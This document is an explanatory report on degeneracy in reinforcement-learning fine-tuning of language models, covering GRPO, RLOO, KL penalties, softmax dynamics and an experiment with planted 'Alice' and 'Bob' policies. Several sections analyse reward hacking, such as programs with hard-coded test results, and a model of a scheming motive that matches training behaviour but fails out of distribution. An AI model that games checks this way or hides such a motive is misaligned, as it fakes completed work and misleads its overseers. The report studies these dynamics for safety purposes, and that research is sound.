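# Why reinforcement learning fine-tuning can reach different solutions from the same setup

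## What reinforcement learning fine-tuning is and why it can have several outcomes

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a stage in training many large language models. A developer samples outputs from a pretrained model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers use RL fine-tuning to make assistants more helpful and to make models better at mathematics and programming.

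The score depends only on the output, and often on only part of it. If a checker tests only the final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky guess get the same score. Two models can therefore satisfy the training objective equally well even if one writes programs that solve the task and the other writes programs that only pass the tests. Degeneracy is the existence of several qualitatively different solutions that satisfy one training objective about equally well. Biologists use the word for structurally distinct systems that perform the same function, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies it in that sense to small networks that learned one task with different internal structures. How much degeneracy matters for a given language model has to be tested, and repeated training often gives much the same result.

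### The training loop

In RL terms, the model is a policy, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Training begins from one exact set of weights, the starting checkpoint, and repeats a cycle. The training program picks a prompt and samples several outputs, called rollouts, from the current policy. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, its reward. The program then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline, usually the group's average reward. Finally, the program makes an update, a small change to the weights that makes rollouts with positive advantage more likely and rollouts with negative advantage less likely.

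The baseline is there to reduce noise. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), estimates it with an additional network that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which drops that network and uses the group instead. For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

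and every token of the rollout receives this same advantage. GRPO also limits how much the policy gains from changing a token's probability in a single update. In the original experiment the developers sampled 64 rollouts per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) is a close relative. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to language models, treating a whole output as a single action. The baseline for each rollout is the average reward of the others:

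$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

If a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, GRPO assigns advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, while RLOO assigns +2/3, +2/3, −2/3 and −2/3. Both methods give the two successful rollouts identical credit, even if their contents are very different. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) points out this limitation of GRPO for tasks that are too easy or too hard.

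In this cycle, the order of the prompts and the sampling of rollouts are random. A seed is the number that sets these random choices. A recipe is everything the developer fixes: the starting checkpoint, prompts, reward, algorithm and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each update). A run is one execution of a recipe with one seed. A recipe's outcome distribution gives the probabilities of the different final models it can produce, and each run produces one sample from that distribution.

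### What the plain objective leaves open

Without further terms, RL fine-tuning maximises expected reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where x is a prompt, y an output and π the policy. Suppose the prompt asks for a program, and the reward is 1 if the program passes some tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that only two outputs pass. Output A computes the answer. Output B contains the expected test results, typed in by hand, and so is a case of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. A policy that produces A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p has expected reward p·1 + (1 − p)·1 = 1. This holds for every p between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many optimal policies, among them one that always solves the task and one that always cheats.

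The same holds when there are more than two answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, without regularisation, any distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximises the objective.

Such ties also make the optimal policy sensitive to small changes in the reward. Adding 0.001 to the reward for A makes p = 1 the only optimum, while adding it to the reward for B instead makes p = 0 the only optimum. Xu (2025) studies the general case in *The Policy Cliff* and shows that a small change in the reward can only slightly change the best achievable value, but can make the optimal policy jump where several actions tie for best. Xu interprets some familiar failures, such as invented justifications for a correct final answer, as rational responses to rewards that leave something out. Developers can also use this sensitivity by adding a small bonus that breaks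 the tie in the direction they want. The theorems are about optimal policies, though, and don't establish which of them a training run will approach.

### A unique optimum on paper

Many recipes add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the starting checkpoint. The objective for one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

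Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and β > 0 sets the price. This objective has exactly one maximiser over all possible distributions:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the reason: the objective is strictly concave in π. If two different policies tied for best, a mixture of them would score higher than either, which is a contradiction. The formula is older than language-model training; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it back through control theory to work by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005).

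If the reference model in the programming task produces A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and failing programs otherwise, then with β = 0.1 the formula multiplies the weight of both successful outputs by exp(10), about 22,000. After rescaling, A has a probability of 75%, B has 25% and failures have less than 0.01%. Outputs with equal reward keep the ratio they had in the reference model, which is three to one here. The penalty therefore gives a unique optimum, but the balance between A and B in that optimum comes from the reference model. If training started from a checkpoint that produced B three times as often as A, the optimal model would cheat by producing B 75% of the time.

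### Why training need not reach it

The uniqueness proof covers all distributions, whereas training adjusts the weights of one neural network in finitely many steps, using randomly sampled rollouts. The objective is concave in the probabilities but generally not in the weights.

Ending somewhere else can also lower the score only slightly. In the example, the ideal policy scores 0.908 after the KL penalty is subtracted. A policy that always gives A, the honest solution, scores 0.880, which is less than 0.03 lower. One that always gives B, the cheat, scores 0.770, still far above the 0.4 of the reference model, where training started. *ARMOR* (2026) notes more generally that this form of KL penalizes a policy for outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, but does not directly penalize it for no longer producing some valid outputs.

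In principle, the penalty can push the probability of a rare output back up. Ahmadian and colleagues include it in the reward, so each rollout receives r − β log(π/π_ref). This gives a bonus to any output that has become less likely than it was under the reference model, but only when that output is sampled. If B's probability has fallen to one in ten thousand, only about one in 160 groups of 64 rollouts contains B. In the other groups, successful copies of A are not compared with a higher-reward B.

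Lowering β does not help. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the reference model with its failing outputs removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot represent this target, optimisation tends towards policies that put nearly all their probability on a few valid outputs. This theoretical prediction is qualitative and does not specify which outputs a given run will keep.

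### Seeds, checkpoints and internal computation

Talk of "different solutions" covers three situations that need different evidence.

In the simplest case, the training recipe stays the same and only the random seed changes. If some runs end with honest programs and others with cheating ones, the recipe alone did not determine the result, so a claim that the data or the algorithm caused the cheating is at best incomplete.

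Alternatively, the developer keeps the prompts, reward and algorithm and changes the starting checkpoint. Runs from different checkpoints may then reach different solutions, even if each run is perfectly repeatable. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, show that the outcome can depend sharply on the checkpoint. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, with no partial credit. Before RL, they made extra checkpoints by supervised fine-tuning (training on given example texts), pushing the model towards the quotation in one case and away from it in the other. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after RL fine-tuning.

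| Starting checkpoint | Qwen2-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the quotation | 28.75% → 99.6% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.48% → 10.0% |
| Trained away from it | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The main explanation is that a policy cannot collect the reward if it never produces the quotation. Actual training of the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B also differed from the ideal. With β = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, the formula for the ideal optimum would raise the model's rate of producing the quotation from 0.48% to about 99%. When Clay and colleagues instead gave partial credit for near misses, the same checkpoint reached nearly 50%.

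Sampling cannot fully explain every difference between checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly published model family, trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. One checkpoint still gained more on average and varied more.

In the remaining case, two models behave alike but compute the behaviour differently, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the difference. The standard example comes from small networks that learn addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 gives 2. Some of them represent numbers as angles and add the angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) identifies a second method in other networks. The researchers found sharp transitions between the two methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention mechanism. Because those are changes to the setup, the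 finding is not evidence that changing the seed alone makes the difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail. Whether two networks compute differently therefore depends partly on how abstractly they are described.

Good test performance does not show which solution training has reached either. For two-layer linear networks, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) derives exactly which internal representations can produce the same function. Some reflect the structure of the task and others do not, and a network with low generalisation error can have either kind.

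Finding one circuit (a set of connected components) in one model and a different circuit in another is only weak evidence that the models differ internally. A single model can contain several circuits that each account for the same behaviour, according to work reviewed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), so both circuits may be present in both models. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) compared which weights RL fine-tuning changed across different seeds, datasets and algorithms, and found that the overlap was well above chance. This overlap makes a shared solution more plausible, although the runs could still change the same weights in different directions.

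### What degeneracy is not

A difference in test scores may be only noise in the test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine finished models through the same mathematics benchmarks 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and were least stable on two tests of 30 and 40 questions, where one question is worth 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The models' weights did not change, so this spread is not evidence that training reached different solutions.

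With enough runs, researchers can separate the noise from real differences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimated spread in true error was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real.

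Loss of output diversity is a separate phenomenon, because it concerns a single model. A policy that used to produce both A and B and now produces only A has lost diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards this narrowing to the expected-reward objective itself. Ten runs might all narrow to A, or six might narrow to A and four to B, and telling these cases apart requires comparing the runs.

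In this report, degenerate solutions must all do well on the objective. Researchers also often call an output or a policy "degenerate" when they mean broken. For example, in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), one network had to send messages that a second network could act on, but under one training order it failed, sending nearly the same message whatever it saw.

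### Earlier work on repeated runs

Seeds were already a well-established concern in RL before anyone applied it to reasoning models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a controller for a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016), even though every run used the same algorithm. This was only one split, so it shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. The experiment also measured only performance, so it shows that some runs did better than others, but not that they learned different kinds of behaviour.

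McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, came closer to that question. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained weights; only the initial weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples varied. On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. The researchers then tested the models out of distribution, on kinds of input not used in training. One test checked whether a model correctly judges that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%. But accuracy varied this widely in only one of six main categories of test sentence, and all 100 models failed on some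 constructions.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues (2022), which suggests that the models differed in kind, not only in degree. The models that handled word order and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight space with low training error, separated by a barrier of higher error.

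D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that perform similarly on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. These models may behave very differently once deployed. The researchers distinguish this from cases where the training data itself favours a misleading cue, such as surgical ink around skin lesions that doctors already suspected were cancerous. In those cases, identically trained models should all share the defect. When a pipeline is underspecified, the defect varies with choices as arbitrary as the random seed. They found such variation in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields using stress tests, which probe specific behaviours that ordinary evaluation leaves out.

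All three works predate RL fine-tuning of reasoning models, and their numbers do not apply to it. McCoy and colleagues gave every run the same labelled examples. In RL fine-tuning, each policy generates its own training data, so early chance differences can change what it learns from later. Ahmadian and colleagues argue, however, that a pretrained language model is a much steadier starting point than the randomly initialised networks of earlier RL, because it already concentrates its probability on a few plausible next tokens. In their experiments, PPO's safeguard against overly large updates took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

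## Two strategies with equal reward: a mathematical model and a language model built to test it

Geodesic Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, studies how a model's state before RL fine-tuning affects the result. In a blog post, its researchers analyse a policy that chooses among three actions, which is simple enough to show exactly how an early chance difference changes later learning. Two actions earn the same reward and the third earns less. Training still tends to favour one of the two equally rewarded actions over the other.

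### The softmax model

The policy has one adjustable number, a logit θ_k, for each action k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Action k always earns the reward r_k, so the policy's expected reward is r̄ = Σ π_j r_j. Raising θ_k makes action k more likely and every other action less likely. In symbols, ∂π_j/∂θ_k = π_j(δ_jk − π_k), where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore

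$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_k} = \sum_j r_j\,\pi_j(\delta_{jk} - \pi_k) = \pi_k r_k - \pi_k \bar r$$

If training follows this gradient in very small steps, the logits obey

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt} = \pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where time t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The bracket is the action's advantage. The factor π_k in front of it means that an action the policy rarely takes gets little credit, however good it is.

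Now let actions 1 and 2 share the highest reward, r*. The logarithm of their odds, ln(π₁/π₂), is simply θ₁ − θ₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (r^* - \bar r)(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$$

The first factor is positive as long as the policy sometimes takes the worse action. The second is positive if action 1 is more likely than action 2 and negative if it is less likely. An initial lead therefore grows, but actions that start exactly tied stay tied. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) had already pointed out that the more likely action gets the larger update in a similar problem with two rewarded actions.

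### The lead grows slowly once reward is high

With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the factor r* − r̄ equals the probability of failure, f. The growth of the lead therefore depends on how quickly failures disappear. The same equations give

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -f^2\left[(1-f)^2 + \pi_1^2 + \pi_2^2\right]$$

When f is small, the expression in square brackets is between 1.5 (an even split) and 2 (one action has almost all the probability), so late in training f is roughly between 1/(2t) and 1/(1.5t). In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster. When several actions tie for best, their proof uses only the sum of those actions' probabilities, so it does not determine how the probability is split among them.

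One action's lead over the other grows because of failures, and the failure rate falls as 1/t, so the lead grows more and more slowly. Once one action dominates, its odds against the other equally rewarded action grow only as the square root of t, so doubling them takes four times as much training. The table follows a policy that starts at (0.12, 0.08, 0.80), where action 1 accounts for 60% of the successes. One unit of time corresponds to one exact gradient step at a learning rate of 1.

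| Time | Failure rate | Split of successes between actions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60 : 40 |
| 13 | 10% | 77 : 23 |
| 67 | 1% | 89 : 11 |
| about 550 | 0.1% | 96 : 4 |

If a developer stopped training at 90% success, the policy would still use action 2 in nearly a quarter of its successes. Action 2 disappears completely only in the limit of very long training.

### One sampled step

Real training only estimates this gradient from sampled rollouts, which Geodesic simulates with RLOO. For a group of G rollouts in which action k appears n_k times and the average reward is r̂, the update is

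$$\Delta\theta_k = \eta\,\frac{n_k}{G}\,(r_k - \hat r)$$

where η is the learning rate. Full RLOO has an extra factor of G/(G − 1), which Geodesic absorbs into η. The only change from the exact version is that sampled frequencies and rewards replace the true ones.

Start at (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), with rewards (1, 1, 0), η = 1 and G = 4. Suppose the group contains one success, by action 1, and three failures. The average reward is 0.25, and the updates are:

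- action 1: ¼ × (1 − 0.25) = +0.1875
- action 2: 0, because no rollout contains it
- action 3: ¾ × (0 − 0.25) = −0.1875

The odds of action 1 against action 2 were even and have risen by a factor of e^0.1875, or about 1.21. GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, 0.433, so the same group would raise the odds by a factor of 1.54.

After the RLOO step, the probabilities are about (0.136, 0.113, 0.750). Action 2 has become more likely even though the policy never tried it, because the other two actions shared the probability that the failures lost. It has fallen only relative to action 1. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that a correct solution loses probability whenever no sample in the group contains it. This describes late training fairly well, but this step is a counterexample for early training, when failures still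 have plenty of probability to lose.

A group like this one comes up 20% of the time from this starting point, and its mirror image, with the single success going to action 2, is just as common. Another 41% of groups contain only failures and change nothing. The first informative group will therefore often tilt the policy toward one action by luck. On the next step, the systematic rich-get-richer effect adds only about 0.013 to the log odds on average, compared with 0.1875 from the single lucky draw. Early in training, a lead arises mostly by chance, and the feedback then slowly enlarges it.

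### Why successful groups freeze the split

A group in which every rollout succeeds changes nothing, whether it contains four copies of action 1 or two of each. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both successes and failures, and so produces any update at all:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. For groups of eight, this is 57% at p = 0.9, 8% at p = 0.99 and less than 1% at p = 0.999. When a policy almost always succeeds, the split between its equally good actions hardly moves. Nothing pushes it further towards the leader, and nothing pulls it back towards balance either. The toy model has no KL penalty to pull it towards the reference model's ratio.

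Lochab and colleagues derive a growth law for GRPO similar to Geodesic's, in which the lead grows in proportion to A⁺(π₁ − π₂), where A⁺ is the advantage of a successful rollout. They conclude that the divergence accelerates as the gap widens, but this holds only while A⁺ stays constant. In a large group with a failure rate of f, GRPO gives a successful rollout an advantage of √(f/(1 − f)), which is 1 at 50% failure and only 0.1 at 1% failure. GRPO's extra division changes how fast the average policy moves along its path, but it scales every logit's update by the same factor, so the path is the same as in the table above.

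### Batch size, learning rate and the spread between runs

Geodesic simulated many runs from a starting point symmetric between the two best actions. The runs ended far apart when groups were small and the learning rate was high, but with larger groups, a lower learning rate and more steps, they stayed closer to the exact-gradient path, along which the two actions stay tied.

The variance that accumulates between runs is roughly proportional to η/G. Each step adds a random amount to the log odds, with variance proportional to η²/G, and covering the same total training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η. Using groups four times as large therefore halves the typical spread, as does cutting the learning rate to a quarter and taking four times as many steps. This approximation assumes small steps. Most of the lasting noise comes from early in a run, because each success counts for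 more then and the feedback has longer to enlarge the resulting lead.

How much this matters also depends on where the policy starts. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps and five seeds per starting point. When the three correct outputs started equal, every seed came to favour one of them. The first output won in three runs and each of the others won once. When the outputs started with 41%, 32% and 27% of the successes, the output with the largest share won all five runs, as it did when they started with 57%, 29% and 14%. A clear favourite at the start can make the result look repeatable, but five wins in five runs is still compatible with the favourite losing as many as 45% of the time.

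### Does the feedback depend on the softmax?

To a large extent it does. Barzdukas and colleagues, whose language-model experiment comes below, compare ordinary gradient ascent with natural gradient ascent, which rescales each update by how strongly the logits affect the output distribution. Under the natural gradient, the probabilities follow the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

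$$\frac{d\pi_k}{dt} = \pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

The probabilities of two actions with equal reward then grow at the same relative rate, so their ratio never changes, as in the ideal KL-penalised policy. The steady growth of a lead therefore comes from ordinary gradient ascent on logits, not from reward maximisation as such. Geodesic lists other parameterisations as an open question.

Sampling can still make a policy settle on one action without that feedback. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained policies by sampled natural gradient on a choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. They used a deliberately bad fixed baseline of −1, so even the zero-reward action had a positive advantage and became more likely each time the policy sampled it. They ran 100 trials at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the zero-reward action, from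 the smallest step size to the largest. When they used the policy's expected reward as the baseline in a three-action version, all the plotted runs reached the best action. The result is a reason to take early sampling luck seriously, but it doesn't predict how GRPO and RLOO will behave, because their baselines are close to the expected reward.

A language model matches neither set of equations, because its outputs share billions of weights and an update to one output changes many others. There is still some evidence that GRPO favours what a model already does. *ReCo* (2026) compares the correct answers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a mathematics competition before and after GRPO. After training, the correct answers had shifted towards those to which the original model gave high probability and away from those to which it gave low probability. The softmax model predicts a shift in this direction.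 However, the result is for one small model, and it measures the probability of an answer's whole text, not which strategy the answer used.

### Honest work that pays 0.8 and a hack that pays 1.0

Exact ties are a special case, so Geodesic also considers two successful actions with different rewards. One is honest work by a model that can solve only 80% of its tasks, which earns 0.8 on average. The other is a hack that always passes the check and earns 1.0. The third action is failure, with reward 0. The log odds of honest work against the hack change at the rate

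$$\pi_{\text{honest}}(0.8 - \bar r) - \pi_{\text{hack}}(1 - \bar r)$$

Near the start, when r̄ is close to zero, honest work's lead over the hack grows if it is more than 1.25 times as likely, so a modest initial lead can outweigh the lower reward. As the policy improves, this threshold rises to 1.67 times at an average reward of 0.5 and three times at 0.7. At 0.8, no lead is enough, because honest work no longer earns more than the average while the hack still does.

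The hack therefore takes over eventually, but this can take a very long time. According to the equations, if the hack has a small probability ε once failures are gone, it needs about 2.5/ε units of time to take over. That is 250 units if the policy hacks once in 100 attempts, and 2,500 if it hacks once in 1,000. Mei and colleagues show the same kind of delay in a simulation of three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, respectively, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the first two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved to the action with reward 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

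With sampled updates, some of Geodesic's starting points led to a wide range of final policies after the same number of steps. Even from a starting point where the exact gradient would have led to honest work, a run could sample the hack early and learn it. More training would make these runs converge. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that sampled softmax training eventually reaches the optimal policy at any constant learning rate. Runs with different seeds can therefore differ after 1,000 steps while still heading toward the same policy, and how much they differ depends on when the developer stops training.

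More generally, when the two actions' rewards differ by δ, the delay is about 1/(2δε). If the hack earned only 0.01 more reward than honest work and started at a probability of 10%, the delay would be around 500 units of time. A near tie can therefore behave like an exact tie for an entire training run.

The average of 0.8 is a simplification because it combines tasks that the model can solve honestly, on which both methods earn 1, with tasks that it can't, on which only the hack earns anything. Training that compares rollouts for the same prompt would reward the hack over honest work only on the second kind of task. Experiments on real runs are needed to find out whether coding models trained with a loophole follow this path.

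### Two motives with the same training behaviour

Geodesic's other extension replaces actions with what it calls cognitive patterns, such as desires, drives or motivations. A pattern c produces action a with probability π(a|c), and the policy is a weighted mixture of patterns. Training changes only the weights. The expected reward of a pattern is then

$$r_c = \sum_a \pi(a|c)\,r_a$$

and the weights follow the same equations as before, with r_c in place of r_k. Two patterns that act alike in training have equal rewards, so their split evolves exactly like the split between two equally good actions.

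Suppose, for illustration, that the policy contains three patterns. An "ineffective" pattern completes 10% of tasks everywhere, and an "aligned" pattern completes 90% everywhere. A "misaligned" pattern completes 90% of the training tasks but only 10% of tasks out of distribution. The ineffective pattern starts at 80%, and the aligned and misaligned patterns split the rest 60:40. By the time the ineffective pattern has fallen to 1%, the ratio of aligned to misaligned is 89:11, as in the earlier table. The policy then completes 89% of training tasks and 81% of tasks out of distribution. If the initial split is reversed, the learning curve is the same and the policy still completes 89% of training tasks, but it completes only 18% of tasks out of distribution.

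In Geodesic's own simulation, three runs with different initial splits also performed indistinguishably on the training tasks, and only the run where the aligned pattern started ahead did well out of distribution. This result more or less follows from the assumptions, since the two patterns behave identically wherever reward is measured. But the simulation also illustrates why more reward on the same tasks would not help, because the extra training would enlarge whichever lead already existed.

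The exact tie is the assumption most open to doubt. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motive might explain the trained actions slightly less well than a sincere one, because a schemer sometimes defects. Weight could then shift to the sincere motive even if it started with far less. How quickly this happened would depend on the size of the difference and on how rare the sincere motive was at the start.

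### Proposition 2.1

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, state the mathematics in this more general form and then build a language model to match it. The two projects are not independent, as Lennie Wells worked on both. Their starting point is a mixture

$$\pi_w(y|x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y|x)$$

in which each component policy π_i stays fixed and the weights w_i are the softmax of trainable logits. A component's reward r_i is its average over the training prompts. Proposition 2.1 assumes exact, continuous gradient ascent and rewards that are not all equal, and it has two parts:

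- Concentration: the weight of every component with less than the highest reward tends to zero.
- Amplification: if two components share the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's strictly increases.

The proof works with v_i = e^(−θ_i), which is small for a likely component. These quantities change at the rate −(r_i − r̄)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the e^(θ_j). Two components with equal reward change at the same rate, so the difference v₂ − v₁ keeps its initial value, c. The ratio of their weights is

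$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{v_2}{v_1} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_1}$$

If component 1 starts ahead, c is positive. Since v₁ keeps falling, the ratio keeps rising, which proves amplification. Concentration takes more work to prove. A worse component's v grows relative to a best component's, and most of the proof goes into showing that this growth has no limit.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader eventually takes all the weight or the tied components settle at some other split. Under the exact dynamics, the leader's share approaches 100%, although the earlier table shows how long that can take. The logit changes, π_k(r_k − r̄), always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is constant. The logits of the worse components fall without limit, so the logit of at least one of the best components must rise without limit, which sends its v to zero. Because the differences between the tied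 components' v values are constant, only the initial leader's v can tend to zero, while the others level off above it.

### Alice and Bob

The researchers needed a language model that was a mixture of known policies. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model from Google, and multiple-choice science questions from a benchmark called ARC-Easy. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", before each question. The questions were the same under both labels.

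They then defined two policies. Under the "Alice" policy, the model introduces itself as Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Under the "Bob" policy, it introduces itself as Bob, refuses under A and answers correctly under B. The researchers wrote 1,500 transcripts showing what each policy would do on 375 questions under each label, and trained the model to imitate them. Afterwards, the model began its answers as Alice or Bob with close to 50% probability each. When the researchers supplied the name, the model followed the matching policy.

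The RL stage used GRPO on 480 prompts, all with label A, with eight rollouts per group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the name. But the name comes first in the output and determines what follows. A rollout that starts as Bob refuses and gets 0, while one that starts as Alice often gets 1. Since GRPO credits every token in a rollout, it makes the token "Alice" more likely along with the correct answer.

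On average over five seeds, the probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy on the same questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. When the researchers trained under label B instead, Bob took over and accuracy under label A fell to 0. The unmodified Gemma model had scored 0.65 on the same kind of test. RL had therefore mostly restored an ability that the planted refusals had hidden, and the model had not forgotten the science behind the questions it now refused.

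The starting accuracy of 0.40 is higher than a 50:50 mixture should produce. If Alice gets about 60% right and half the answers come from Bob, accuracy should start at 0.30 and rise to 0.60. The researchers trace the difference to their evaluation, which always picked the most likely next token. When Alice was even slightly more likely than Bob on a question, the model answered as Alice every time. In preliminary tests with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did go from 0.30 to 0.60.

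The researchers repeated the experiment with other models and with less artificial versions of the set-up. The table shows accuracy before and after RL. Each row is an average over five runs, except the last, which is an average over three. Results usually varied by no more than a few percentage points between seeds.

| Version | Questions used in RL | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Gemma 3 1B | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
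| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38% → 79% | 39% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% → 65% | 35% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two different question sets, no labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| Reasoning in English or Chinese, no names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

In the version with wrong answers, the unhelpful policy gives the letter after the correct one. The remaining 15% arises because the model sometimes misjudges which letter is correct, and the letter after its mistaken choice can be the right answer. The last version is perhaps the most informative, because its policies differ in the language they reason in, which also varies in real models. One policy reasons in English and answers only under label A, while the other reasons in Chinese and answers only under label B. RL under label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning under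 label A from 40% to 95%, even though the reward never depended on the language and training included a KL penalty.

A larger version had six labels, A to F, and 20 policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. The researchers trained on A, D and F. Ten of the 20 policies answer correctly on any one of these labels, so training on one label alone could not have separated those ten. Only the policy ADF earns reward on all three. Its probability rose to nearly 1, accuracy on the three trained labels rose to about 60%, and accuracy on B, C and E fell to 0. ADF had started as one of many policies with similar probability, so this result was due much more to the reward than to an early lead.

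### How far the experiment tests the model

The Alice and Bob results support the concentration half of Proposition 2.1. They don't test what happens when two policies earn equal reward, because under label A, Alice earns reward and Bob earns none. The recipe, specifically the choice of training prompts, determined which policy won, with the same result in all five seeds. Testing a tie would require a version in which both policies answer correctly under A and differ only under B.

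Another of the paper's experiments comes close to this, although the researchers built it to illustrate a different problem. They labelled questions with years and planted three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the transcripts. The researchers first ran RL on questions labelled 2025, which the 2025 and 2026 policies both answer correctly, so the two tied on reward. If RL had only removed the 2024 policy and kept the other two at three to one, the 2025 policy could have ended with at most 75%, but it ended with 81%. Amplification predicts this, but the evidence is weak because the three-to-one ratio describes the transcripts and may not have been exactly the model's own, and because picking the most likely token can exaggerate a lead. A second round of RL, on questions labelled 2026, broke the tie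 and brought the 2026 policy to 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

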